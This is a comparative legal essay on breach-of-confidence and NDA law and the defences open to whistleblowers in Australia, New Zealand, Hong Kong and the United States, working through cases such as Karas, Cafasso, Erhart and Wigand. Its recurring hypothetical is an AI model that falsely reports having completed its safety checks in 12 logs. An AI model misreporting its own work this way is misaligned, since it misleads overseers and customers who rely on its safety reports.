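The Federal Court has since adopted Gummow's dissent. In *Crown Resorts Limited v Zantran Pty Limited* (2020), the lead claimant in a class action against the casino company Crown wanted to interview several of its former employees, whose contracts bound them to secrecy. *Can I have your confidential information for my trial preparation*, an article by the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, explains that the first judge released them from these obligations so that they could talk to the claimant's lawyers and give them documents. Three appeal judges unanimously reversed his decision. Chief Justice Allsop approved Gummow's principle and said that Australian law has no broad public-interest defence. A contract is unenforceable if it would impede the administration of justice, but a judge has no general power to set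 promises aside to make a lawsuit run more smoothly.

The fullest recent statement comes from a dispute between two lawyers, Jason Karas and Skip Lipman, who owned a law firm in Adelaide with linked practices in Hong Kong and London. In March 2021 Karas secretly agreed to merge the Hong Kong practice with the firm Mishcon de Reya, and in May he and Lipman signed an agreement dividing their businesses. When Lipman learned of the merger, he had the Adelaide firm's email servers searched and used what he found to sue Karas. Karas asked for an interim injunction to stop Lipman using the emails, which Karas said were confidential to the Hong Kong practice.

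In *Karas v LK Law Pty Ltd* (2023), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Karas. Two of them, in joint reasons that the third largely shared, said he would have won the appeal if the emails had not disclosed an apparent iniquity. The evidence gave a strong basis for saying that he had breached his duties of loyalty as a director and partner, and he had allegedly used the emails to do so.

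The standard of proof helps a defendant. Even at trial she needs only a prima facie case of iniquity, meaning enough evidence to support the accusation if unanswered, though a bare allegation is not enough. The court does not then weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in confidentiality, whereas an English judge might agree that the company had behaved badly and still find against her after weighing the two.

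A discloser's position is weaker before trial. The judges applied the ordinary test for interim injunctions, and no equivalent of section 12(3) of the Human Rights Act raised the bar for the claimant. If it is unclear whether the evidence establishes a prima facie case, the court should normally protect the secret until trial. Lipman succeeded because the judges could not see how Karas would answer the accusation, even if they assumed most of the disputed facts in his favour.

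The Federal Court of Australia also narrowed the categories. The information itself must disclose the iniquity, so material that merely helps to prove an accusation is not enough. Neither negligence nor misleading conduct in breach of a statutory standard appears to qualify, though both can be civil wrongs. A deliberate breach of a duty of loyalty does qualify, which the judges explained by the special importance equity attaches to such duties.

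This result is strange. Karas's alleged wrong hurt one former business partner and his firm, and it defeats a claim of confidence, but misleading customers does not, even though it may hurt thousands. Gummow's phrase "of public importance" seems to have had very little effect. The laundry's misleading circular, which was at least arguably a misdeed in England in 1967, would probably not be one in Australia now. The hypothetical safety researcher would also lose her most promising argument, that her company had misled customers about the model's safety reports.

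Her NDA would create a further problem, because Gummow framed his principle for claims in equity. In a 2002 case about a former employee of the insurer GIO, who had given a statement to lawyers suing the company, a New South Wales judge held that the principle did not apply where the employer relied on a contract. He found the authorities divided on whether iniquity defeats a contractual promise at all, and decided the point against the employee because the evidence did not show that the information disclosed any iniquity. A decision by the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland (1994) quotes a leading textbook, co-written by Gummow, which advises judges to look to the contract where there is one and resist bringing in equitable ideas. The same decision shows that judges have often ignored this advice and let the two kinds of claim overlap. Still, an Australian employer with a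 signed agreement has good reason to sue on the agreement alone.

### New Zealand and Hong Kong

New Zealand courts have stayed closer to English law. *Breach of Confidence*, a 2009 guide on the Media Law Journal website, describes a public-interest defence that is likely to cover threats to public safety or welfare as well as crime, deception and serious maladministration by powerful private bodies. The more harm a disclosure does, the more useful it must be to the public, and a judge may ask what the journalist did to verify the story. The courts have still gone to some lengths to protect trade secrets. Koomen adds that in *European Pacific Banking Corporation v Fourth Estate Publications*, reported in 1993, Justice Henry took much the same approach as Powell in *Westpac* and considered whether people could discuss the subject without the confidential documents.

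Hong Kong left the Commonwealth when it returned to China in 1997, but its courts kept the common law and still cite English and Australian cases. Its High Court considered the choice between the English and Australian approaches in *The University of Hong Kong v. Hong Kong Commercial Broadcasting Co Ltd*, a claim that began in 2015. The judge accepted Lord Goff's principle from the English *Spycatcher* case and found that courts had allowed disclosure to detect or prevent wrongdoing, to prevent miscarriages of justice and to protect public health and safety. But he shared some of Gummow's unease, because he thought a "simple uncalibrated weighing exercise" would give people little guidance and an ill-defined defence would weaken agreements that people had relied on.

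He noted that Australia's defence was narrower but did not describe the law in Australian terms. He turned instead to the textbook by Toulson and Phipps, which London Regional Transport had cited without success in 2001. The question in the textbook is whether disclosure would prevent "a serious risk of public harm". That question limits the judge's discretion without depending on wrongdoing by the company.

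### The breath-testing machine under each rule

If Lion had sued its two former employees and the newspaper in these courts on the facts of March 1984, it would probably have won in most of Australia. Nobody accused it of wrongdoing, so neither Gummow's principle nor Sheppard's, which required at least a breach of legislation, would have applied. Koomen suggests that Lion might have committed a wrong if it had continued to promote the machine as reliable while suppressing evidence that it was not. That was a reasonable argument in 1994, but after *Karas* it would probably fail, because misleading customers apparently does not count as such a wrong. The newspaper would also have struggled to show a real and direct interest in redressing the wrong, though a motorist facing prosecution would have one.

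Powell would have reached the same result, perhaps with more regret. His remarks about MI5 fit the case fairly well, since the Home Office had an interest in defending the machine, as MI5 did in defending itself. But without some impropriety he would not have weighed the competing public interests. Even if he had found some, he would probably have kept the injunction until trial, and drivers would have gone on being convicted in the meantime.

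Kirby would have let the newspaper publish. Unreliable evidence in criminal trials is clearly a matter of serious public concern, and he did not think the defence required wrongdoing. The Hong Kong judge would probably have agreed, because his list includes miscarriages of justice and a motorist warned about the machine could insist on a blood test. In New Zealand the answer might have depended on whether people could debate the machine without seeing the memoranda. They could hardly have done so in detail, because the faults were the confidential information.

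In Australia, the former employees would have had one good argument, based on *A v Hayden*. Courts were convicting people on the machine's readings, and a promise to hide its faults from those courts has at least a slight tendency to affect the administration of justice. On that argument, Lion could not have used a contract to stop them from telling prosecutors or the defence lawyers in a pending case, but the argument would not have covered disclosure to a newspaper.

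The safety researcher could not rely on this argument in an Australian court. No criminal trial depends on her company's model, so disclosure would protect customers who may be relying on false reports, but not the justice system.

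## Cafasso v General Dynamics: American reports to the government

American courts usually treat the question as one of contract. The employer sues on the agreement the employee signed, and the employee relies on the public-policy limit, the rule that a court will not enforce a contract term when a stronger public policy weighs against it. The judge can accept that the information is confidential and still refuse to enforce the promise, so the judge seldom needs to decide, as Gummow did in Australia, whether information about wrongdoing can be confidential at all.

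The usual statement of the rule is section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published in 1981. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. Under section 178 a term is unenforceable if legislation says so, or if the interest in enforcing it is "clearly outweighed in the circumstances" by a public policy against enforcement. In favour of enforcement, the court considers:

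- what the parties were justified in expecting;
- any forfeiture, meaning what a party would lose if the court refused to enforce the term;
- any special public interest in enforcing that particular term.

Against enforcement, it considers:

- how strong the policy is, judging by legislation and court decisions;
- how likely a refusal to enforce the term is to further that policy;
- how serious and how deliberate any misconduct was;
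- how directly the misconduct is connected with the term.

Misconduct is only one factor here, so in theory someone who warned of a danger that nobody had wrongly caused could succeed. But the policy must appear in legislation or court decisions, so a judge cannot simply ask, as an English judge can after *Lion Laboratories*, whether the public interest in knowing is stronger. The word "clearly" also means the employer wins close cases, and in California the employee has to prove the defence.

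### A promise not to tell the regulator

In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), the California Court of Appeal applied section 178 to a clause that kept misconduct from regulators. Loralynn Halferty had inherited about $200,000. In 1993 she put $89,950 into two property partnerships and a company on the recommendation of Marion Hixon, a securities agent who ran all three. Other advisers told her the investments were risky. Hixon agreed to repay her with interest, but only if she signed an agreement not to tell anyone about the events behind it, including "any administrative, law enforcement or regulatory agency".

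Halferty signed but then complained to Hixon's employer. The employer replied that Hixon had done nothing wrong but later dismissed her. The NASD, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, investigated and barred her from working with any of its members. Hixon sued Halferty for breaking the clause, and Hixon's estate continued the claim after her death.

The court refused to enforce the clause. The estate could point only to the general interest in settling disputes, and refusing to enforce the clause did not undo the settlement. The federal securities laws and the NASD's rules weighed against enforcement. Hixon had admitted that the clause was meant to hide her improper sales from the NASD and her employer, so the court regarded the clause as misconduct in itself. The Arcadia agreements in *ABC v Telegraph*, which let employees go to the police and regulators, would be much easier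 to defend on this reasoning.

The court also said that public policy can come from the rules of a voluntary regulatory body. An employee who discloses a lawful risk would find it difficult to rely in the same way on her company's published safety commitments. Congress had authorised bodies like the NASD, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the NASD, but a company's commitments normally have no such backing.

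The judges distinguished an earlier case that is also unhelpful to her. In that case, a dispute over loan guarantees by a Philippine government entity, a California court upheld a confidential settlement because the settlement did not require anyone to withhold evidence or break a duty to disclose. An AI company with no duty to disclose its test logs could make the same argument.

Securities regulators have since gone further than was necessary in *Cariveau*. According to FINRA, the NASD's successor, a settlement must not stop a person from approaching a regulator on her own initiative.

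### Eleven gigabytes

Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, a defence contractor in Arizona. Her job included protecting the government's rights in inventions the company developed under government contracts. In February 2004 a voicemail from an engineer led her to believe that the company planned to abandon patent applications for some of these inventions and to delay telling the government for as long as its contracts allowed. The government might then miss its chance to pursue the patents, and the company could keep the inventions as trade secrets. She thought this was fraud and broke federal regulations. She told her manager and asked for an audit of the legal department, but the company gave her request too low a priority to carry it out.

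In 2006 General Dynamics abolished Cafasso's department. In April she told an Army adviser on procurement fraud that she feared the company would destroy documents. He said that the government had a right to see evidence of fraud, but he did not ask her to copy anything. In her last weeks at work she downloaded 26,690 emails and attachments, and then more than ten gigabytes of company files. The material included correspondence with the company's lawyers, trade secrets that appeared to belong to Lockheed Martin and Motorola, and a patent application that the Patent Office had placed under a national security secrecy order. If one file in a folder looked relevant, she took the whole folder without checking the rest.

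General Dynamics sued Cafasso within days after she left the company. She then sued it under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment, and General Dynamics brought its contract claim in that case too.

In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al.* (2009), Judge Neil Wake of the federal trial court in Arizona ruled for the company without a trial. He noted that Cafasso had not even suspected the company of sending the government a false bill, or of making a false record to avoid paying what it owed. Breaking a regulation is not enough under the False Claims Act, and the Act did not cover the company's plan, even if it might have seemed unfair or fraudulent.

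The contract claim was straightforward. Cafasso had promised not to disclose confidential information, not to remove company documents without written consent, and to return everything when she left. She broke all three promises, the first by giving files to her own lawyers. She argued that public policy entitled her to gather evidence for a False Claims Act case. Wake accepted that such a public interest might override an agreement, but he did not think that enforcing this one would harm that interest. The Act protects employees only for "lawful acts". Cafasso also filed her lawsuit before she or her lawyers had read the files, so she did not need them to start it. She had told the Army adviser that she feared the company would destroy documents, but she testified that she was worried about two databases falling out of use.

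The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling in 2011. It saw "some merit" in an exception for people pursuing False Claims Act cases (Borger, 2019, *What confidential documents may a whistleblower take?*). The judges left the question of adopting one for "another day" because no exception they could imagine would cover Cafasso's "vast and indiscriminate appropriation" of files. They said that anyone relying on such an exception would have to show why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to the claim.

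The exception the judges had in mind was for people alleging fraud on the government, so even if a later court adopted it in full, it would not help the hypothetical safety researcher with her 12 false reports. The Ninth Circuit also upheld an award of legal fees against Cafasso for the contract claim, and in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems, et al* (2011), the trial court ordered her to pay another $64,849.50 for the appeal.

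### An auditor's disclosures, one by one

Charles Matthew Erhart became an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego in 2013 and signed a similar confidentiality agreement. He came to believe that the bank had held back information when answering an SEC subpoena. In early 2015 he contacted the SEC, and in March, a day after his supervisor resigned abruptly, he contacted the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator. He had been copying bank files to his own email account and computer, and he now copied more to a USB drive.

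That October he sued the bank for retaliation. *The New York Times* reported the lawsuit the next day, and shares in the bank's parent company fell by 30 per cent. Within days the bank sued him for breach of contract, among other things.

In *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2017), the bank asked Judge Cynthia Bashant to dismiss his whistleblowing defences before trial. She found strong interests in favour of enforcing the agreement, including the bank's trade secrets and the privacy of its customers. She found an equally recognisable policy against enforcement in the state and federal laws that protect whistleblowers. Then she applied the section 178 test separately to each thing he had done:

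- **Reports to the SEC and the OCC.** The policy clearly outweighed the agreement, which the bank could not enforce against these reports.
- **Copying the files.** A jury would have to decide whether this was reasonably necessary to support his allegations. Erhart said that he had picked documents related to specific allegations and had seen all of them in the course of his work. The judge noted that whistleblowers often need documents to be believed, and that copies protect evidence from destruction.
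- **Emailing his mother a spreadsheet that contained customers' social security numbers.** If the jury found that he was protecting relevant evidence from a reasonably perceived risk of destruction, the agreement would give way. If not, the bank could recover.
- **Talking to the press.** None of the statutes he relied on protected leaks to the media, so he would have no whistleblowing defence if the bank proved one. It had shown only that he and his lawyer had communicated with a reporter.
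- **Describing the bank's affairs in his public court complaint.** He could do so as far as was reasonably necessary to pursue his claim.

Erhart's choice of recipient therefore affected the result much as Egdell's did in *W v Egdell*. Bashant, however, took her list of acceptable recipients largely from statutes, while Bingham had to work out for himself who the responsible authorities were.

Her approach to copying is more favourable to employees than Saini's remark in *Payone v Logo*, but not all American courts share it. She cited a 2007 Virginia decision, also under California law, in which the judge refused to let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents because they might help to expose a violation. In a California case, by contrast, the whistleblowers had taken only documents about the alleged fraud, and the judge found nothing wrongful in that. Borger found that courts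 had most often dismissed employers' claims outright where the employee was exposing fraud on the government. The precedents are also open to dispute. Wake read an Illinois ruling of 2004 as refusing immunity to an employee who secretly gave documents to the government, while Borger reads the same ruling as protecting her.

How an employee gets the documents also matters. Bashant contrasted Erhart with a man who, after losing a promotion, searched his supervisor's desk in the evening, copied a list that ranked employees for layoff, and showed it to a colleague who was due to be laid off. The Ninth Circuit had held that age discrimination law did not protect this conduct. Based on these cases, Borger advises whistleblowers to take only relevant documents, only from files they see in the ordinary course of work, to leave out privileged legal documents, and to give the copies only to a lawyer.

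Erhart's case went to a three-week trial in 2022. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2023), Bashant records that the jury rejected all six of the bank's claims, including breach of contract, and awarded Erhart $1.5 million for retaliation and defamation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the bank's appeal that October, according to Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025).

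The result favours Erhart but is weak as a precedent. The appeal concerned his own claims, not the confidentiality agreement, and the Ninth Circuit marked its ruling as non-precedential, so it did not settle the question it had left open in *Cafasso*. The case also took Erhart ten years to finish. The bank had also sued his mother and his former girlfriend, although neither had passed on any of its information.

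The researcher's copying would probably pass Bashant's test for quantity if she took only the 12 logs and her own analysis, as that would resemble Erhart's copying. Taking the whole testing archive would be closer to what Cafasso did. Either way, she would have difficulty with the purpose of the copying, because Bashant asked whether removing the documents was necessary to support allegations of wrongdoing, and the researcher has no wrongdoing to allege.

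One of the statutes Erhart relied on, a federal banking law, might help her a little. It protects employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as well as gross mismanagement, even if nobody has broken the law. This shows that Congress has sometimes thought warnings about lawful dangers worth protecting. But an AI company would answer that Congress protected bank employees and could have extended that protection to everyone. Unless an AI statute contains a similar policy, the company probably has the stronger argument, because section 178 requires the policy to clearly outweigh the agreement.

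### Immunity for reporting suspected crimes and other violations

Legislation can also settle whether a disclosure is protected, without any balancing. The most general federal provision is the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Congress drew on an earlier draft of Menell's *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017), which proposed a safe harbour for people who reveal trade secrets when reporting illegal conduct.

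The immunity is in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code. Under the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, a person is not liable "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for disclosing a trade secret if the disclosure meets three conditions:

1. She makes it in confidence.
2. She makes it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
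3. She makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

A separate provision covers documents filed in court under seal. The immunity extends to contractors and consultants, but it does not excuse unlawful access to the material. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information. An employer that omits it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

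The second condition is fairly generous because it accepts a report to any government official. The federal trade secrets law already exempted reports to the government, but the text of the amendment in U.S. Congress' *Immunity from Liability for Confidential Disclosure of a Trade Secret* (2016) shows that the older exemption required the government body to have lawful authority over the violation. An employee who writes to the wrong agency is therefore safer under section 1833(b) than under Scott's approach in *Re a Company's Application*, where the authority had to be responsible for investigating. If the immunity had existed in 2006 and Cafasso had met the third condition, it would also have covered her disclosure to her lawyers, at least against a trade secrets claim.

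The third condition excludes lawful risks, because both versions of the exemption require a "suspected violation of law". This protects someone whose suspicion turns out to be wrong, but not someone who knows that the conduct is legal and thinks it dangerous. If the researcher sends the 12 logs to a government official with a letter explaining that her company has complied with every rule and that the model is unsafe anyway, the immunity does not cover her disclosure. The word "solely" could also be a problem if she suspects a minor violation but writes mainly because she wants the government to regulate the model.

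Even for people who qualify, the immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, which does not obviously include a claim for breach of an NDA. An employer could therefore leave trade secrets out and sue on the contract. The employee would still have a strong argument under section 178, because Congress has stated a policy in favour of exactly this type of report, but a judge would have to accept it.

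### Reports to the SEC

The second federal rule applies to the contract itself. The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 as part of the whistleblower programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act, a reform of financial regulation. The rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC's staff directly about "a possible securities law violation". It expressly counts enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to enforce one, as impeding. It exempts only certain agreements about the legal representation of a client.

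The report must therefore concern a possible violation of securities law and be made to the SEC's staff. The rule does not cover reports to the OCC, or reports to the SEC about matters unconnected with securities. Within those limits it is stronger than section 1833(b), because it stops the company from using the contract at all. In *Erhart*, Bashant relied on it as a further reason why the bank could not enforce its agreement against Erhart's reports to the SEC.

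The SEC can also punish violations of the rule. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* describes settled cases since 2015, mostly about agreements that companies had asked departing employees to sign. The SEC has also charged a broker-dealer and two investment advisers over agreements with their clients. Bishop discusses these charges in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* and notes that a rule beginning "No person" could seemingly apply to anyone. On that reading, it would bind an AI company whose shares are not publicly traded.

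The rule helps someone worried about a lawful risk only if the company has said something to investors about it. Suppose the researcher's employer raised money by telling investors that its model reported reliably on its own safety checks, when its managers knew about the 12 false reports. She could report a possible fraud on investors to the SEC's staff, with the test results as evidence, and the company could not lawfully enforce her NDA to stop her. The SEC could act over the statement to investors, though it has no general power to keep an unsafe model off the market. If the company had described the fault accurately to investors, or had not mentioned the safety checks, she would probably have no securities violation to report.

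## Brown and Williamson v Wigand: telling the American public

Jeffrey Wigand told his story to a television programme, and none of the federal protections for reports to officials covers that. From 1989 he ran research and development at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest tobacco company in the United States, which fired him in March 1993. In CBS's 60 Minutes episode *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), he said that he had joined to make a less harmful cigarette, and that a company lawyer had cut discussion of such a cigarette from the minutes of a scientific meeting. He also said that the company refused to remove coumarin, a flavouring that causes liver tumours in mice, from a pipe tobacco because doing so would hurt sales. Brown & Williamson called his accounts of his conversations with its president, Thomas Sandefur, absolutely false.

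Cigarettes were legal, so most of what Wigand knew concerned a lawful but very large risk. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) put the number of Americans who died of smoking-related illnesses at 425,000 a year. But Wigand also accused Sandefur of perjury for testifying to Congress in 1994 that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Even a judge who accepted only the old iniquity rule could have treated this allegation as information about a crime. Wigand's case was therefore easier to defend than that of the hypothetical safety researcher, whose company has broken no law.

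### A lifelong promise

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand a few months after firing him, for breaking an earlier confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance package. It also cut off his severance pay and his family's health insurance. One of his daughters had spina bifida. He settled by signing a stricter, lifelong agreement, and the company restored the insurance. According to Brenner, he could break the new terms by discussing anything about the company.

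The employees in *ABC v Telegraph* had settled for substantial payments, but Wigand signed partly to recover insurance that his family already had and badly needed. That might have helped him argue that a court should not hold him to the agreement, but no court ruled on it.

### Why CBS shelved the interview

In early 1994 Lowell Bergman, a producer for *60 Minutes*, asked Wigand to explain documents from another tobacco company, Philip Morris. CBS paid him $12,000 plus expenses for this. In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview about Brown & Williamson.

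In September CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, warned that broadcasting the interview could make the network liable for tortious interference, which means wrongfully inducing someone to break a contract with a third party. Truth is a defence to libel but not, in itself, to tortious interference. CBS dropped the interview in November.

*Fighting Back* (Shepard, 1996) reported that media lawyers disagreed about how much danger CBS faced. Henry Kaufman, of a group that supported media defendants, said no company had ever won such a claim over a published story. Several lawyers thought CBS was vulnerable only if it had given Wigand something of value to break his agreement. It then emerged that CBS had promised to protect him financially if the company sued him for libel, and not to broadcast the interview without his approval. These promises and the earlier consulting fee made the claim look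 stronger.

CBS had other reasons to be cautious. It was about to merge with Westinghouse, and some of the executives involved in the decision stood to gain more than a million dollars each from the merger. A spokesman said the merger had played no part. Whatever the motive, Wigand's agreement had kept the interview off the air, even though CBS was not a party to it.

### The order and the deposition

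On 17 November the New York *Daily News*, which had obtained a draft of the programme's script, published Wigand's name and main allegations anyway. Four days later Brown & Williamson sued him for fraud, theft and breach of contract, and a Kentucky judge temporarily barred him from disclosing information that the order treated as trade secrets.

Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies to recover public money it had spent on smoking-related diseases, and it wanted Wigand's evidence. A Mississippi judge let him give sworn pre-trial testimony while the Kentucky order was still in force. Brown & Williamson immediately asked for Wigand to be held in contempt of that order. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995), the Kentucky Supreme Court suspended the order in early December and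 agreed to hear his appeal. But Brenner describes him as under a restraining order at the end of January, so the suspension may have been temporary or partial.

Wigand's side moved the case to federal court, and the company asked that court to send it back. Simpson (1996), in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Wigand*, therefore had to decide which court should hear the dispute, not whether Wigand had been entitled to speak.

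In late January *The Wall Street Journal* published extracts from the confidential deposition, and on 4 February CBS finally broadcast the interview. Its correspondent Mike Wallace told viewers that a lawsuit was still possible. Brown & Williamson dropped its suit against Wigand in 1997, as part of the tobacco industry's settlement with state attorneys general.

No court ever decided whether the public interest excused what Wigand told CBS. It therefore remains unsettled whether an American company can enforce a promise of silence against an employee who warns the public about a lawful product, or recover damages from the broadcaster. The end of the case does not suggest how a judge would have ruled, because the company dropped its claim as part of a much larger deal. Seven states were suing over smoking-related costs by early 1996, and Mississippi's attorney general had praised Wigand's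 evidence on *60 Minutes*. An employee who warned about an AI model might not have that kind of support from state governments.

### A privilege for public health and safety

A court that wanted to excuse Wigand could have drawn on the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, which the American Law Institute published in 1995, the year of the Kentucky suit. Section 40 sets out when a person is liable for acquiring, using or disclosing someone else's trade secret. According to comment c, people usually disclose trade secrets for profit, and the law on other disclosures was unclear. The comment says courts would probably recognise a privilege (a legal excuse) for disclosing information "relevant to public health or safety".

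The drafters listed crimes and torts (civil wrongs) separately, so the privilege for health and safety does not seem to require wrongdoing. It is the closest American counterpart to the defence in *Lion Laboratories v Evans*. It would depend on three things, and Wigand's case shows how they might pull in different directions:

- **The nature of the information.** The effects of nicotine and of burning additives plainly concern public health.
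- **The purpose of the disclosure.** Comment c gives the example of a former employee who reveals secrets in retaliation for losing his job, and says that he is liable. Brown & Williamson would surely have relied on this, since Wigand was openly angry about how it had treated him. He could have replied that he spoke more than two years later, after watching tobacco executives testify to Congress.
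- **How the person obtained the information.** Wigand learned much of it as head of research, so he did not have to steal it.

Motive mattered less in *Lion Laboratories*, so an angry employee may have a better chance in England than under comment c. The rule on testimony is firmer. A witness whom the law compels to reveal a trade secret in court proceedings is not liable, which suggests that Wigand was better protected when he testified in Mississippi than when he spoke to CBS. The same rule could protect the hypothetical researcher if customers sued over the model and summoned her as a witness, but they would probably sue only after the harm had happened.

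A more serious weakness is that section 40 does not govern claims for breach of contract. Brown & Williamson sued on the agreement, so Wigand would still have needed the public-policy limit in section 178 of the Restatement of Contracts. The privilege in comment c could at most have helped him show a policy in favour of disclosure. The federal immunity for trade secrets did not yet exist.

Another comment in the Restatement of Unfair Competition might help an employee whose NDA is very broad. Under that comment, courts should generally enforce a promise to keep a genuine trade secret. A promise that covers other information must be reasonable, and it may fail if the likely harm to the public outweighs the employer's interest. The researcher could therefore argue that 12 false reports are not a trade secret. Under Michigan's statute, for example, the value of a trade secret must come from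 keeping it from people who could profit from it, and her company would mainly want to keep the false reports from its customers. The company could reply that competitors would like to know about them too, and the internal documents would probably contain technical details that do qualify.

American courts have rarely, if ever, decided a case on the privilege in comment c. In *Private Data, Public Safety*, Fan (2015) describes courts as conflicted about when to protect company secrets that matter to the public. Kapczynski (2022) points to several largely forgotten Supreme Court cases that rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know. Those cases may support an argument for the privilege, but an employee cannot safely assume that a judge will accept it. When companies have tried to stop outsiders from publishing their secrets, judges have mostly considered free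 speech rather than the privilege.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech or publication before it happens. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the press against the government, including the courts, and American judges presume that a prior restraint is invalid. Damages or a prosecution after publication are easier to justify, because by then the public has the information and a court can judge what the publisher said.

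The Supreme Court laid down the rule against prior restraint in *Near v Minnesota* in 1931, when it overturned an order against an antisemitic newspaper that attacked local officials. It allowed rare exceptions, such as stopping the publication of troop movements in wartime. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of American policy in Vietnam. The rule protects publishers much more strongly than section 12(3) of the British Human Rights Act does.

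CBS had benefited from this rule. In 1994 it planned to show film that a worker had shot with a hidden camera inside a South Dakota meat-packing plant. The plant's owner obtained an injunction on the ground that the film revealed confidential practices. Justice Blackmun of the Supreme Court suspended the injunction, saying that such an order was acceptable only if the harm from publication would be "both great and certain". Yet a year later CBS shelved the Wigand interview. The rule against prior restraint protected CBS from an order blocking the broadcast, but Kaden was worried about having to pay damages afterwards.

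### Ford's secrets on a website

Robert Lane, a student, ran a website about Ford cars. In 1999 he published internal Ford documents he had received anonymously, probably from current and former employees. They covered quality problems with the Mustang Cobra's engine and Ford's plans on fuel economy and emissions. When Ford said it would sue, he posted about 40 more documents. Lane knew that Ford's employees owed it a duty of confidence and that some of his sources were breaking it.

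In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane*, Judge Edmunds (1999) thought Ford had strong evidence that Lane had violated Michigan's trade secrets law, but she refused to forbid him to publish. The federal appeals court above hers had ruled in 1996 that a company's commercial interests could not justify stopping *Business Week* from publishing confidential papers from a lawsuit. Under that ruling, a court could impose a prior restraint only if publication threatened "an interest more fundamental than the First Amendment itself", even if the publisher had obtained the papers improperly.

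Edmunds distinguished the first documents, which covered engine faults and emissions and dealt with matters of public concern, from the later ones, which looked more useful to Ford's competitors. But she refused the order for both, so Lane did not have to prove that anyone was in danger. He could still be liable for damages and possibly be prosecuted, and he had agreed to an order not to solicit secrets from Ford's employees. Ford did not appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, so the ruling is only a trial court's and does not bind other judges.

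### A secret without public concern

Four years later the California Supreme Court reached a different result. Film companies protected DVDs with an encryption system whose details were trade secrets. A Norwegian, Jon Johansen, worked them out from licensed software and wrote a program, DeCSS, that let people copy the films. Andrew Bunner put the program on his website, partly so that Linux users could play DVDs. The association that licensed the encryption obtained a preliminary injunction (the American equivalent of an interim injunction) against him and others.

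In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court accepted that computer code is speech but held that the injunction against Bunner was compatible with the First Amendment. Because the injunction protected property and did not target any opinion, the court asked whether it restricted more speech than necessary to serve a significant public interest, and concluded that it did not. The court also held that the injunction was not a prior restraint, because the trial judge had issued it over Bunner's earlier unlawful conduct and not because of his message.

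The judges gave considerable weight to the kind of secret involved. In *Bartnicki v Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court had protected people who broadcast and published an illegally recorded telephone call about a union's pay negotiations, because the call concerned a public issue. It had left open how to treat trade secrets and other information "of purely private concern". The Californian judges put DeCSS in that category, since Bunner had not posted it to comment on anything and only encryption enthusiasts would read it for its ideas. They distinguished the meat-packing case partly because dirty meat seemed to be a matter of public concern. They declined to follow *Ford v Lane*, which they thought had relied on a precedent that assumed, without explanation, that such an order was a prior restraint.

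Justice Moreno agreed that courts could sometimes issue such injunctions but disagreed about prior restraint. An injunction before trial can suppress lawful speech before a court has properly decided whether the law protects it, and he thought Bunner's case carried this danger. His objection seems right, at least for a warning that will be out of date by trial.

The majority called its decision "quite limited". It had assumed that the trade secret claim was sound and sent the case back for a lower court to check that assumption. In 2004 that court found that the injunction was not justified, because the program had already spread too widely to remain a trade secret.

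*Bunner* leaves some room to publish a safety warning. A model that falsely reports completing its safety checks is much closer to the contaminated meat than to DeCSS. But the judges also said that a link to a public issue is not enough if people can debate the issue without the secret. In California, a journalist could therefore probably publish the researcher's summary, but would have more trouble publishing technical details that readers do not need. The English judges in the London Underground case drew a similar line when they allowed a report to be published without its figures.

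### Why the employee is worse off than the publisher

Edmunds based her refusal on the fact that Lane had no confidentiality agreement with Ford. He had once agreed to ask Ford before posting its documents, but she did not treat this as a confidentiality agreement. In a footnote, she said that a court could stop someone from revealing a trade secret in breach of an employment contract, because the First Amendment does not protect that breach. One of her examples was *Snepp v United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a former CIA agent. He had published without the agency approval that his agreement required, and he lost the proceeds even though the material was not classified.

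The usual justification is that the employee chose to give up some freedom to speak in return for a job and access to secrets, whereas a journalist did not. This is persuasive for a formula or a customer list, but weaker for an agreement like Wigand's, which covered almost everything about the company and was signed under pressure. Moreno's worry about silencing people before trial also applies to employees, although their promise makes it easier for a company to show that it will win.

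An outsider can still be liable under the trade secrets laws of Michigan and California if he publishes a secret knowing that his source broke a duty by revealing it. The Californian judges compared such a person to someone who knowingly buys stolen goods. Journalists also take a greater risk if they recruit or pay an employee than if they receive documents unsolicited, as Lane did.

If the researcher's employer learned of her plans in time, an American judge could order her to keep silent and might well do so. Once a journalist had her summary, the company would find it very difficult to stop publication, but it could still sue her for damages.

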